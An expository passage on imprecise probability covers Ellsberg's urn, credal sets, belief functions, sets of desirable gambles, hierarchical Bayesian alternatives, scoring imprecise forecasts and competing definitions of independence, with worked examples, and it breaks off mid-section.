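# Imprecise probability and compositional representations of incomplete belief

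## What a single probability distribution leaves out

Imprecise probability is a family of mathematical models of belief. In the standard theory, an agent has one exact probability for every event it can consider, while in these models it may have only bounds on a probability, or a set of probability distributions. Statisticians, engineers, economists and philosophers use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) motivates them with the question of how likely it is that global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If someone answers 0.75, it is hard to see what could make that a better answer than 0.75001, or what could settle whether the rise is more likely than at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin.

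### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known case against exact probabilities comes from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are green or blue in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. A person first chooses between betting on red and betting on green. She then chooses between betting on "red or blue" and betting on "green or blue". Each bet pays one unit if it wins and nothing otherwise.

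Many people bet on red in the first choice and on "green or blue" in the second. Both times they pick the bet with a known number of winning balls (30, then 60) over one where that number could be anywhere in a wide range.

No single distribution yields this pattern. Let *r*, *g* and *b* be the probabilities of the three colours. If someone who goes by expected value prefers the bet on red to the bet on green, then *r* > *g*. If she also prefers "green or blue" to "red or blue", then *g* + *b* > *r* + *b*, so *g* > *r*, which contradicts the first condition. A dislike of risk does not explain the pattern either, because all four bets have the same two payoffs and differ only in the chance of winning.

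Leonard Savage's axioms are conditions on preference under which a person chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility with one probability distribution. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, held that many reasonable people neither follow these axioms nor wish to when their information about probabilities is ambiguous, and that their behaviour is nonetheless deliberate and orderly.

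That claim describes how people choose, and does not by itself show what is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pattern robust among many experimental subjects but by no means universal, and cites later experiments in which it was rarer than the literature usually assumes. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer an explanation that needs only precise probabilities. In ordinary life a stranger who offers a bet probably has some advantage, and people may carry that suspicion over to the urn. A simple game-theoretic model of this suspicion produces Ellsberg's choices. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) therefore overstates the case slightly when it calls imprecise probability "the resolution" of the paradox, since there are several.

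A defender of exact probabilities can also decline to share the preference. If she treats every possible number of green balls as equally likely, she gives each colour probability 1/3 and is indifferent between the bets in each pair. This is coherent, but she would assign the same three probabilities if she knew that the urn contained thirty balls of each colour, and the two situations seem very different.

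She has a partial answer. Suppose she draws a green ball, puts it back and draws again. For the urn of known composition, her probability of green stays at 1/3. For the unknown urn, it rises to about 0.45, because the first draw is evidence that green balls are plentiful. A precise distribution over compositions therefore captures the difference between known chances and ignorance in how she would learn, but not in what she would pay for a bet today, which is where the difference seems to matter to Ellsberg's subjects.

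### Sets of distributions

To state the alternative exactly takes a few definitions. Let $\Omega$ be the set of possible states of the world, here the three colours. A probability distribution $p$ gives each state a number that is zero or more, and the numbers add up to one. The probability of an event is the sum over the states in which it happens. A gamble $f$ gives each state a payoff, and its expectation is the average payoff weighted by probability:

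$$E_p(f) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} p(\omega)\, f(\omega).$$

If a bet pays 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its expectation equals the event's probability, so a theory of expectations covers probabilities as a special case.

*Knightian uncertainty* is uncertainty to which the agent can attach no single probability. A *credal set* is the usual way to represent it: Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define it as a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. The *lower expectation* of a gamble is its smallest expectation over the set, and the *upper expectation* is its largest:

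$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{p \in P} E_p(f), \qquad \overline{E}(f) = \max_{p \in P} E_p(f).$$

For a bet on an event these are the event's lower and upper probability.

In the urn, red has probability 1/3, green can have any probability *g* from 0 to 2/3, and blue has the remaining 2/3 − *g*. The credal set is the set of all distributions (1/3, *g*, 2/3 − *g*), which form a line segment from *g* = 0 (no green balls) to *g* = 2/3 (no blue balls). An expectation is linear in *g*, so its smallest and largest values are at the endpoints.

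| Bet on | Winning balls | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| green | 0 to 60 | 0 | 2/3 |
| blue | 0 to 60 | 0 | 2/3 |
| red or blue | 30 to 90 | 1/3 | 1 |
| green or blue | 60 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The same method works for gambles with more than two payoffs. A gamble that pays 3 on red, 1 on green and 2 on blue has expectation 7/3 − *g*, so its lower expectation is 5/3 and its upper expectation is 7/3.

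Lower probabilities do not add up as ordinary probabilities do. Green and blue each have lower probability 0, yet "green or blue" has lower probability 2/3, because no distribution in the set makes both colours improbable at once. Adding the separate lower bounds for green and blue would give 0 and lose this information. Lower and upper probabilities do determine one another, though, because the upper probability of an event is one minus the lower probability of its opposite. "Not green" has lower probability 1/3, so green has upper probability 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, as in the table.

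The requirements that the set be closed and convex also need some defence. A closed set includes its boundary, so a smallest expectation always exists. A convex set contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it. The urn has only 61 possible compositions, but the segment also includes all the values between them. Isaac Levi, the philosopher who named credal sets, argued for convexity on the ground that a person torn between two distributions should not rule out any potential resolution of the conflict, and that weighted averages seem to be potential resolutions. The argument is not conclusive, because including the averages can lose a property that both distributions share. For example, two events can be independent under each distribution but dependent under their average.

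The credal set reproduces Ellsberg's pattern if the agent ranks bets by lower expectation, a rule known as *maximin*. The agent then takes red over green (1/3 against 0) and "green or blue" over "red or blue" (2/3 against 1/3). This result depends heavily on the rule, since an agent with the same credal set who ranked bets by upper expectation would choose the other bet in each pair.

Katie Steele, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, has also pointed out that the set rationalizes Ellsberg's choices only if the belief itself is indeterminate. If the set instead represented a person's uncertainty about an exact distribution that she has but cannot identify by introspection, at least one member of the set would make her choices optimal by the ordinary standard, and the proof above shows that none does.

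### Where incomplete belief comes from

A belief can be indeterminate for quite different reasons, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The reason philosophers discuss most for doubting that a single probability distribution can represent belief is that evidence is sometimes too thin to fix a number. Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* states this view well in order to attack it: even an agent with unlimited computers and brain upgrades would still seem to go wrong by having a very precise degree of belief. An online summary of the paper retells his example of a stranger who pulls one odd object after another from a bag, including a tube of toothpaste. No particular probability seems right for what comes out next.

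Scarce evidence alone does not produce this. Elga contrasts the bag with the question of whether an even number of people were born in 1984. Almost nobody has any evidence about that, yet 50% still seems right, by symmetry. In the bag case, no evidence points anywhere in particular. An interval does not remove all the arbitrariness, since someone has to choose its endpoints. *Should you go with your best guess?* concedes this but argues that a set of distributions is still less arbitrary than a single one. That limited claim seems right.

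An agent may also have no opinion at all on some questions. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin imagined a tennis match between two players you have never heard of. You may have no preference between a bet on one player and a bet on the other, and Mark Kaplan insisted that being undecided in this way differs from finding the bets equally good. Adding a small bonus to one bet can reveal the difference, because it would make you prefer that bet if you were indifferent but may well not if you are undecided.

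A credal set can represent such gaps by containing every distribution that agrees with the opinions the agent does have. Suppose she is sure that a coin is fair and has no view about the match. Her set then contains every joint distribution that gives heads probability 1/2. Her beliefs restrict the probability of "heads, and the first player wins" only to the range from 0 to 1/2. Her belief about the match alone is *vacuous*, meaning that her set allows every distribution over its outcomes.

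In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard objects to using vacuous belief to represent having no evidence, partly because it conflicts with plausible comparisons of confidence. Someone certain that one urn holds only green marbles should be more confident of drawing green from it than from an urn she knows nothing about. But the vacuous set includes a distribution on which green is certain from the unknown urn too, so not every distribution in the set makes green more probable from the known urn. Rinard also argues that in certain cases an agent who starts from vacuous belief cannot learn from experience. Both objections apply to the fully vacuous set but not to cases like Ellsberg's urn.

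The remaining source is a world too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe completely. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of their game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class, but a strategy that does well against everything in the class may not itself belong to it. For example, if Alice considers only opponents who play rock, paper and scissors with fixed frequencies, and Bob adapts to her as she adapts to him, all her hypotheses about Bob are false. A larger class requires a more sophisticated learner, whose own strategy may again fall outside the class. Kosoy and Pathak therefore let a hypothesis describe the world only partially, with a credal set for whatever it leaves open, and ask how well an agent can learn when none of its complete hypotheses is true.

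David Dalrymple describes situations where probabilities are not enough, including one with a possible opponent. A coin is unfair by more than 5%, in an unknown direction. An agent may bet on heads, on tails, or on a fair twenty-sided die showing 12 or more, which has probability 0.45. Whatever single probability she gives to heads, either heads or tails has a probability of at least 0.5, so the die is never her best bet. But if whoever supplied the coin might have predicted her bet and rigged the coin against it, the die looks sensible. Its lower probability is 0.45, while that of heads and of tails could be as low as 0.

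One can reply that she should consider the hypothesis "the coin lands opposite to my bet" and judge each bet by what would happen if she made it. This works, and if rigging is probable enough, the die is her best choice. But she then has a separate distribution over the coin for each choice she might make, rather than a single one. Whether this still counts as using precise probability is partly a matter of definition. The reply is also close to what Al-Najjar and Weinstein say about Ellsberg's subjects, so the coin is better evidence that agents need to model opponents than that they need credal sets to do it.

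More computing power would help with some of these sources of incomplete belief but not others. It would help an agent whose environment is fixed and merely large, but not one whose opponents grow along with it. If the view that Elga attacks is right, it also would not help anyone form an exact belief about what the stranger will pull from the bag. Much of the philosophical dispute is about this difference. Defenders of precise probability tend to hold that only limits of computation and introspection keep anyone from exact beliefs, while defenders of imprecision say that an agent without those limits could still lack the evidence for them.

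### Origins

Doubts about exact degrees of belief are about as old as the modern theory of probability. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. However, he took probability to be a logical relation between propositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* leaves open whether he would have welcomed sets of distributions. In the same year, the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty, now called Knightian uncertainty. Levi, who developed credal sets from the 1970s on, insisted that refusing to name a number may express a "very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one, rather than confusion. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gathered earlier work into a general theory and did much to establish the field's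 name. The subject has had a scholarly society since 2002. At the society's 2026 summer school in Munich, Martin (2026) went further than Levi in *Statistics, imprecise probabilities, and possibilistic inferential models*, saying that reliable, probability-like statements of uncertainty from data must be imprecise.

### Five demands

To be useful, a representation of incomplete belief should do five things. It should *express* what the agent believes without adding opinions she does not have. It should let her *combine* beliefs about separate matters into a belief about the whole, preferably with the same result in any order. It should let her *update* on new evidence without overturning her own sensible plans. It should *guide choice*, which a credal set does only together with a decision rule, as Ellsberg's urn shows. It should also let her *compute* the answers. The urn's credal set has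 two endpoints to check, but a belief that depends on *k* coins of unknown bias has up to 2^*k* extreme cases.

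## The main representations, from intervals to sets of acceptable bets

The credal set for Ellsberg's urn is easy to write down because it is a line segment. Most sets of distributions have no such short description, so researchers have devised simpler representations that need less storage but can express fewer sets. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki, 2008) compares several of them, for a finite number *n* of outcomes, by which credal sets each can produce. One representation generalizes another if it can produce every credal set that the other can. The comparison does not cover how beliefs change, and two representations that produce the same credal set may have different rules for learning.

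Much of what follows uses one example. Tomorrow may be rainy or dry, and windy or calm, which makes four outcomes.

### Possibility measures and probability intervals

A possibility distribution gives each outcome a degree between 0 and 1, and at least one outcome must get 1. The possibility of an event is the highest degree among its outcomes, and its necessity is one minus the possibility of the opposite event. One can read the necessity as a lower probability and the possibility as an upper probability.

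Suppose a forecaster is at least 60% sure of rain and has no further opinion. She gives possibility 1 to both rainy outcomes and 0.4 to both dry ones. Rain then has lower probability 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and upper probability 1, and wind can have any probability. A single probability distribution cannot express this because it would have to assign exact probabilities to rain and wind. Possibility distributions also suit an expert who gives nested ranges, such as one who is 50% sure that a length is between 9 and 11 metres and 90% sure that it is between 5 and 15.

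Possibility distributions are limited because they give every event either lower probability 0 or upper probability 1. Some outcome has degree 1. If it lies in the event, the event has possibility (upper probability) 1, and if it lies outside, the event has necessity (lower probability) 0. So no possibility distribution can represent the belief that a coin lands heads with probability between 1/4 and 3/4.

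Probability intervals can. They give each outcome *x* a lower limit *l*(*x*) and an upper limit *u*(*x*). They also fit Ellsberg's urn exactly, since a range for each colour is enough to fix its credal set. The lower probability of an event *A* is

$$\underline{P}(A) = \max\Big(\sum_{x \in A} l(x),\; 1 - \sum_{x \notin A} u(x)\Big).$$

For "green or blue" in the urn, the second term gives the correct value of 2/3. The formula assumes that some permitted distribution reaches each limit, so the limits may need tightening first. For example, if heads has the range 0.2 to 0.5 and tails the range 0.3 to 0.6, heads cannot fall below 0.4, because tails would then exceed 0.6.

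Probability intervals do not generalize possibility distributions, however, as the forecaster's belief about rain shows. Her tightest limits for single outcomes are 0 to 1 for each rainy one and 0 to 0.4 for each dry one. The formula turns these limits into a lower probability for rain of only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, but her original lower probability was 0.6. The order of representations is therefore only partial from the start.

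### Belief functions

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a representation that puts probability on sets of outcomes. A mass function *m* gives each nonempty set a number that is zero or more, and the numbers add up to one. Mass on a set means that the evidence supports the set as a whole and does not divide the support among its members. The belief in an event adds up the mass that must fall inside it, and the plausibility adds up the mass that could:

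$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B).$$

These are also lower and upper probabilities. They arise naturally from incomplete data, as in an example from Quaeghebeur (2024) in *Introduction to imprecise probabilities*. Eight people take a cheap blood test that cannot tell group A from group B. Five results are "A or B", one is AB and two are O. Using the observed frequencies as masses gives 5/8 to the set {A, B}, 1/8 to AB and 2/8 to O. The probability that someone has group A or O is then at least 2/8 and at most 7/8.

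Quaeghebeur adds two treatments whose effectiveness depends on the blood group. The first has effectiveness 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1 for groups A, B, AB and O, and the second has 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. With the masses above, the expected effectiveness of each treatment ranges from 0.425 to 0.4875, but the first is better if at most two of the five ambiguous people have group A, and the second is better if three or more do. An expensive test shows that three do, so the second treatment is better, with an expected effectiveness of 0.4625 against 0.45. The credal set behind the bounds retains this information about how the treatments compare, which is lost when each treatment is bounded separately.

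A belief function can also represent an agent who gives rain probability exactly 0.6 and has no view about wind. It puts mass 0.6 on the pair of rainy outcomes and 0.4 on the dry pair. Probability intervals cannot represent this agent's beliefs, for the same reason as before. But intervals can express some beliefs that no belief function can. Suppose we know only that none of three outcomes has a probability above 1/2. Each pair of outcomes then has lower probability 1/2, and each single outcome has lower probability 0. A belief function with these values would have to put mass 1/2 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 3/2, but masses must sum to 1.

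Possibility measures are the belief functions whose sets with positive mass are nested, each inside the next. For example, the forecaster's "at least 60% sure of rain" corresponds to mass 0.6 on the rainy pair and 0.4 on the set of all four outcomes. Belief functions also include p-boxes, which engineers use to bound the probability that a quantity is at or below each threshold. Destercke and colleagues observe that p-boxes are good for assessing whether a load will exceed a limit, but much worse for assessing whether it will stay close to a target.

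Researchers still disagree about what the masses mean. Shafer took Bel(*A*) as a degree of belief with no unknown probability behind it. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Reasoning with random sets*, treats belief functions as a description of random observations that are themselves sets, as in the blood test. He also reports that Dempster and Shafer complained of continuing confusion about the interpretation. This matters in practice because Dempster's rule for combining belief functions needs a justification, and treating the numbers as odds at which the agent offers to bet does not provide one.

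### Credal sets and lower expectations

An agent who gives a lower probability to every event, subject only to consistency, can express everything described so far, but not some simple comparisons. Suppose you think a football team is at least as likely to win as to lose, and you have no other opinion about the match. Your credal set contains every distribution over win, draw and loss that gives a win at least the probability of a loss. The only informative bound on an event is that a loss has probability at most 1/2. The distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) satisfies that bound but makes a loss twice as likely as a win, so bounds on events don't capture your opinion.

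Bounds on gambles keep it. A gamble that pays 1 for a win and costs 1 for a loss has lower expectation 0, and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) violates this, since it gives the gamble expectation −0.2. For this reason Walley's theory starts with lower expectations of gambles and treats lower probabilities as a special case. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, state the conditions that a lower expectation must satisfy, for all gambles *f* and *g* and every positive number λ:

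$$\underline{E}(f) \ge \inf f, \qquad \underline{E}(\lambda f) = \lambda \underline{E}(f), \qquad \underline{E}(f+g) \ge \underline{E}(f) + \underline{E}(g).$$

The rules that meet these conditions correspond one-to-one with closed, convex sets of distributions, so a credal set and its lower expectation describe the same belief.

The conditions can also be interpreted in terms of prices. The agent would buy a gamble at any price below its lower expectation and sell it at any price above its upper expectation. At prices in between, she need not do either. With a single distribution, the two expectations coincide, so she is always willing to take at least one side of a bet.

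Credal sets can take a lot of storage because their shapes can be arbitrarily complicated. With two outcomes, a credal set is a segment with at most two endpoints. With three outcomes, the distributions form a triangle, and a credal set can be any convex region inside it. Storing a polygon with a thousand corners means storing every corner, and a disc has infinitely many extreme points. The table gives the number of stored values for each representation.

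| Representation | Values for *n* outcomes | Values for 10 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Single distribution | *n* − 1 | 9 |
| Possibility distribution | at most *n* − 1 | 9 |
| Probability intervals | 2*n* | 20 |
| Belief function | up to 2^*n* − 2 | up to 1,022 |
| Lower probability of every event | 2^*n* − 2 | 1,022 |
| Credal set | no fixed limit | no fixed limit |

These are worst cases. The blood test needs only three masses, and your opinion about the football team is a single inequality. Storing the inequalities that define a credal set often takes far less space than listing its corners, but the agent must then work out what the inequalities imply.

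### What stated bounds imply

People usually give bounds on a few gambles rather than a whole credal set. Three ideas from Walley's theory describe what one can do with these bounds.

A list of bounds *avoids sure loss* if at least one distribution satisfies all of them. The name comes from betting. If a bet on rain and a bet on dry weather each pay 1 when they win, someone who buys the first for 0.6 and the second for 0.5 spends 1.1 and gets back 1 whatever the weather. No distribution gives rain a probability of at least 0.6 and dry weather a probability of at least 0.5. In finite problems, bounds lead to a sure loss exactly when no distribution satisfies them all.

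A list of bounds is *coherent* if it avoids sure loss and each bound is as tight as the others allow. *Natural extension* finds the tightest bound that the list implies for any gamble, which also tightens any listed bounds that are consistent but too loose. Zaffalon and Miranda compare this with logic, where a set of sentences can be consistent, has consequences, and is a theory if it contains all its consequences.

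With finitely many outcomes, natural extension is a linear program, which means minimizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Suppose the agent has given lower bounds $b_1, \dots, b_k$ for gambles $f_1, \dots, f_k$. The lower expectation of a new gamble *f* is the solution of

$$\min_p \sum_{\omega} p(\omega) f(\omega) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\omega} p(\omega) f_i(\omega) \ge b_i \ \text{for each } i, \quad \sum_\omega p(\omega) = 1, \quad p \ge 0.$$

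An upper bound on a gamble gives a lower bound on its negative. If no *p* satisfies the constraints, the list incurs sure loss.

Take a forecaster who says that rain has probability at least 0.6 and that "rain and wind" has probability at most 0.3. How probable must rain without wind be? The program minimizes *p*(rainy, calm) subject to

$$p(\text{rainy, windy}) + p(\text{rainy, calm}) \ge 0.6, \qquad p(\text{rainy, windy}) \le 0.3.$$

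Subtracting the second constraint from the first shows that *p*(rainy, calm) is at least 0.3. No tighter bound follows, because the distribution that gives 0.3 to each rainy outcome and 0.4 in total to the dry ones reaches this value. If the forecaster had also said that rain without wind has probability at least 0.1, her three statements would avoid sure loss but would not be coherent, and natural extension would raise 0.1 to 0.3. Although she gave no separate opinion about wind, her two original statements imply that its probability is at most 0.7, because calm, rainy weather has probability at least 0.3.

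Every linear program has a second form, the dual, with the same optimal value. Here it looks for the highest price μ at which buying *f* is at least as good, in every outcome, as some combination of deals the agent already accepts:

$$\max \mu \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\omega) - \mu \ge \sum_i \lambda_i \big(f_i(\omega) - b_i\big) \ \text{for each } \omega, \quad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

In the example, the forecaster buys a bet on rain for 0.6 and sells a bet on "rain and wind" for 0.3. The combination costs 0.3 and pays 1 exactly when the day is rainy and calm. The minimization is over distributions, but its dual involves only bets and prices, so one can do the calculation without mentioning probability.

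### Sets of acceptable bets

Peter Williams and later Walley started from this observation and represented a belief directly by the set *R* of gambles that the agent accepts, usually called desirable gambles. Zaffalon and Miranda give four conditions for such a set to be coherent. It must contain every gamble that cannot lose and might win, and it must not contain the gamble that always pays zero. It must also contain every positive multiple of each gamble in it and the sum of any two gambles in it. A coherent *R* is therefore a convex cone without its tip. Natural extension adds the gambles that cannot lose and might win to those the agent has named, and closes the result under sums and positive multiples.

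The conditions are slightly stricter than avoiding sure loss because they also exclude *partial loss*, where the agent accepts a gamble that might lose and cannot win. A bet that costs 1 if it rains and pays nothing otherwise is not a sure loss, but nobody should accept it.

A coherent set determines a lower expectation, because the agent buys *f* at any price μ for which *f* − μ is in *R*. A lower expectation does not determine a coherent set, because it does not specify which gambles on the boundary of the cone the agent accepts. Zaffalon and Miranda illustrate this with people who regard the same coin as fair. Suppose Ann accepts a gamble only if its payoffs on heads and tails have a positive sum. Ben accepts all of these gambles and also accepts winning some amount on heads and losing the same amount on tails. Both give heads probability exactly 1/2, and no set of distributions separates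 them, even though Ben favours heads by less than any positive number.

The boundary matters most when an agent learns something to which she gave probability zero. Suppose a coin can land heads, tails, or on its edge, and if it lands on its edge it rolls left or right. The agent gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each and the edge probability zero, but she also thinks that a coin on its edge would be equally likely to roll either way. She cannot recover that conditional opinion from the probability distribution alone, because Bayes's rule would divide zero by zero.

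A set of desirable gambles can hold it. Let her judge each gamble by its average payoff on heads and tails. She accepts it if the average is positive, rejects it if the average is negative, and in a tie accepts it exactly when its payoffs for the two ways of rolling have a positive sum. This set satisfies all four conditions. The conditional lower expectation given an event *B* then uses gambles that someone calls off, with no payment either way, unless *B* happens:

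$$\underline{E}(f \mid B) = \sup\{\mu : B(f - \mu) \in R\},$$

where *B*(*f* − μ) pays *f* − μ if *B* happens and zero otherwise. A bet called off unless the coin lands on its edge always reaches the tie, so the second comparison decides it, and rolling left gets conditional probability 1/2.

With a credal set, the cautious rule is much less informative, because the bounds conditional on *B* are vacuous if even one member of the set gives *B* probability zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's standard rule drops such members and conditions the others, which works only if at least one member gives *B* positive probability. *Irrelevant and independent natural extension for sets of desirable gambles* (2014) shows that coherence alone may not determine the conditional bounds when *B* has lower or upper probability zero. A coherent set of desirable gambles determines these bounds even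 then, and *Exchangeability and sets of desirable gambles* (2009) includes a proof that the set remains coherent after updating on any nonempty event.

Zero-probability evidence is routine with continuous quantities. If two quantities have a joint normal distribution, every exact value of the first has probability zero, yet learning that value should still leave a normal distribution for the second. Storing conditional lower expectations alongside the unconditional one also handles this, as Zaffalon and Miranda acknowledge, but it does not help in the case of Ann and Ben. In a finite problem where every possible observation has a positive lower probability, desirable gambles add little beyond convenience in proofs. The storage they need also has no fixed limit, because a cone can have as complicated a shape as a credal set, and the agent must also record which parts of the cone's boundary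 belong to it.

### A distribution over distributions

All these representations are based on the assumption that a single distribution is too definite to express weak evidence. Hierarchical Bayesian models cast doubt on this assumption, because they use a single distribution that includes uncertainty about other probabilities. The defender of exact probability used a simple hierarchical model when she spread her belief over the possible compositions of Ellsberg's urn.

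Lassiter (2020), in *Representing credal imprecision*, argues that hierarchical models represent the difference between strong and weak evidence better than sets of distributions do. For a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, a hierarchical model might start with a uniform distribution over the bias, which gives heads probability 1/2 on the next toss. After 150 heads in 300 tosses, that probability is still 1/2, but the standard deviation of the bias has fallen from about 0.29 to about 0.03, reflecting the stronger evidence.

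A set of distributions can fare much worse here. Suppose the agent starts with every beta distribution over the bias. These are bell-shaped, U-shaped, flat or lopsided curves with two positive parameters *a* and *b*, and each gives heads probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Seeing 150 heads and 150 tails adds 150 to each parameter, so the probability of heads becomes

$$\frac{a + 150}{a + b + 300}.$$

Since *a* or *b* could have been enormous to begin with, this expression still takes every value between 0 and 1, so three hundred tosses have not narrowed the bounds at all. This is why, as Rinard complains, an agent who begins with vacuous belief may be unable to learn. Updating each distribution separately never removes one from the set for predicting the data badly, whereas updating a distribution over the set would make the bad predictors less probable.

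Lassiter also gives little weight to the common observation that people cannot name an exact probability. Speakers follow grammatical rules they cannot state, and exact probabilities could similarly guide choices even if people cannot identify them by introspection. This is a fair reply to arguments that rely on people's hesitation to name a number, but not to the argument that thin evidence does not justify an exact probability.

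The weak point of a hierarchical model is its top level, where someone has to choose a distribution over biases. Without evidence, that choice seems as arbitrary as the exact probability it replaced. Even a uniform distribution depends on how one describes the quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument by Jake Chandler that uses the time ice spends in a cloud and the rate at which it falls, which are inversely related. If one knows only that a time is between one and two hours, a uniform distribution over the time gives probability 1/2 to its being less than an hour and a half, while a uniform distribution over the corresponding rate gives 2/3. The set of all distributions treats both descriptions alike, but, as the coin example shows, an agent who starts from such a set may never learn.

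Lassiter grants that the charge of unjustified learning policies still applies to his model. He answers pragmatically that no learner can make progress without some initial bias, that evolution has presumably given humans workable biases, and that an arbitrary choice is better than being unable to learn. Adding a second level that is not a probability distribution has its own difficulties. Gärdenfors and Sahlin attached a degree of reliability to each distribution in a set, but Cattaneo objects in *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning* that this second-order measure has no clear interpretation.

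Defenders of credal sets can also learn from data if they start from slightly less than complete ignorance. Walley proposed a model in 1996 that, for the coin, amounts to fixing the sum *a* + *b* at some number *s* and letting the ratio of *a* to *b* vary freely. The initial bounds on the probability of heads are still 0 and 1. With *s* = 2, the bounds after 150 heads in 300 tosses are 150/302 and 152/302, or about 0.497 and 0.503. After a single toss that lands heads, they are 1/3 and 1, whereas the uniform hierarchical model gives a single probability of 2/3.

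Walley's model therefore shows that sets of distributions can learn, but it still requires an arbitrary choice of *s*, which controls how fast the bounds narrow. It requires fewer such choices than a complete distribution over biases, and after many tosses the difference hardly matters. After only one toss, the interval from 1/3 to 1 seems a more honest summary than 2/3, at least if the agent knew nothing beforehand. An agent with relevant experience of other coins has good reason to prefer the hierarchical model.

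Lassiter concedes that the hierarchical model does not explain Ellsberg's choices when combined with ordinary expected value. But the width of an interval does not reliably measure how much evidence it is based on. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, an agent may have wide bounds despite having plenty of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats it as unsettled whether imprecise models represent the weight of evidence better than precise ones.

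### Can an imprecise forecast be accurate?

A different objection concerns accuracy. The Brier score penalizes an exact probability forecast by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This score is *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster with an exact probability minimizes her expected penalty only by reporting it. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) that no score consisting of a single real number is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts.

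Suppose a forecaster reports that rain has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the scoring rule gives this report the same penalty whether or not it rains. An exact forecast of 0.5 always gets a penalty of 0.25. If the penalty for the interval is 0.3, forecasting 0.5 is better whether or not it rains, so nobody should report the interval. If it is 0.2, a forecaster whose exact probability is 0.5 does better by misreporting it as the interval. If it is 0.25, the score does not distinguish the interval from 0.5. The same problems arise when the interval's penalty depends on whether it rains. Each exact forecast has a pair of penalties, one for rain and one for no rain, and these pairs trace a curve. The interval's pair must lie above, below or on that curve, and these positions lead to the same three problems respectively.

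Critics conclude that imprecise belief cannot be a way of pursuing accuracy, because some exact belief is always at least as accurate. The objection is serious because a popular justification of probability theory relies on accuracy: for any degrees of belief that break the probability axioms, some that obey them are closer to the truth in every possible state of the world. Credal sets have no equally simple accuracy-based justification.

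Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane also constructed a *lexicographic* score to get around this problem. It consists of more than one number, and a later number matters only if the earlier ones tie. The score is strictly proper for a forecaster who uses maximin or a related rule of Levi's. In the example, an additional number could distinguish the interval from the forecast of 0.5 that gets the same penalty. Whether the score is strictly proper has to depend on the decision rule, because a forecaster with a credal set has a range of expected penalties for each report and needs some way to rank these ranges before she can say which report is best.

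One can also reject the demand for a single number for accuracy. Defenders of imprecision already deny that a rational agent must be able to rank any two bets, so they have little reason to accept that any two belief states must be comparable in accuracy. This reply is consistent, but if some belief states are not comparable in accuracy, an agent cannot use accuracy alone to determine how wide her bounds should be. She needs a separate account of what her evidence supports.

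## Joining beliefs about separate things: the several meanings of independence

An agent who has a credal set for each of two coins does not yet have one for the pair. With exact probabilities, independence is enough to fill the gap. If a penny lands heads with probability *p*, a dime lands heads with probability *q*, and the two are independent, then both land heads with probability *pq*. Similar products give the other three outcomes, so there is exactly one joint distribution. The probability that the coins match (both heads or both tails) is

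$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac12 + 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

Now suppose the agent knows only that each coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Her bounds on the probability of a match could be as narrow as 0.48 to 0.52 or as wide as 0 to 1, depending on how she thinks the coins are related.

De Campos and Moral (2013), in *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities*, trace the difficulty to two ideas behind the ordinary definition of independence. Irrelevance means that learning about one variable does not change beliefs about the other. Factorization means that the joint belief is a product of the separate ones. The two ideas lead to the same definition for a single distribution but not for credal sets. Cozman, in *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, lists about a dozen resulting definitions.

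### Joining the two coins

*Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities* (Couso, Moral and Walley, 1999) matches each definition to a way of drawing balls from urns, and one can do the same with coins. In each case the agent takes the largest joint credal set that satisfies the definition, so that she adds no further opinion.

*Unknown interaction* assumes nothing about how the coins are related. The joint set contains every distribution whose marginals (the distributions for each coin alone) are in the two original credal sets. One such distribution gives probability 1/2 to two heads and 1/2 to two tails, so the coins always match. Another gives 1/2 to each mismatched outcome, so they never match. Both are allowed because each coin still lands heads with probability 1/2, so the bounds on the probability of a match are 0 and 1. This suits a case where someone may have glued the coins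 together. It is hardly a form of independence, because seeing the penny land heads widens the bounds on the dime's probability of heads from [0.4, 0.6] to [0, 1].

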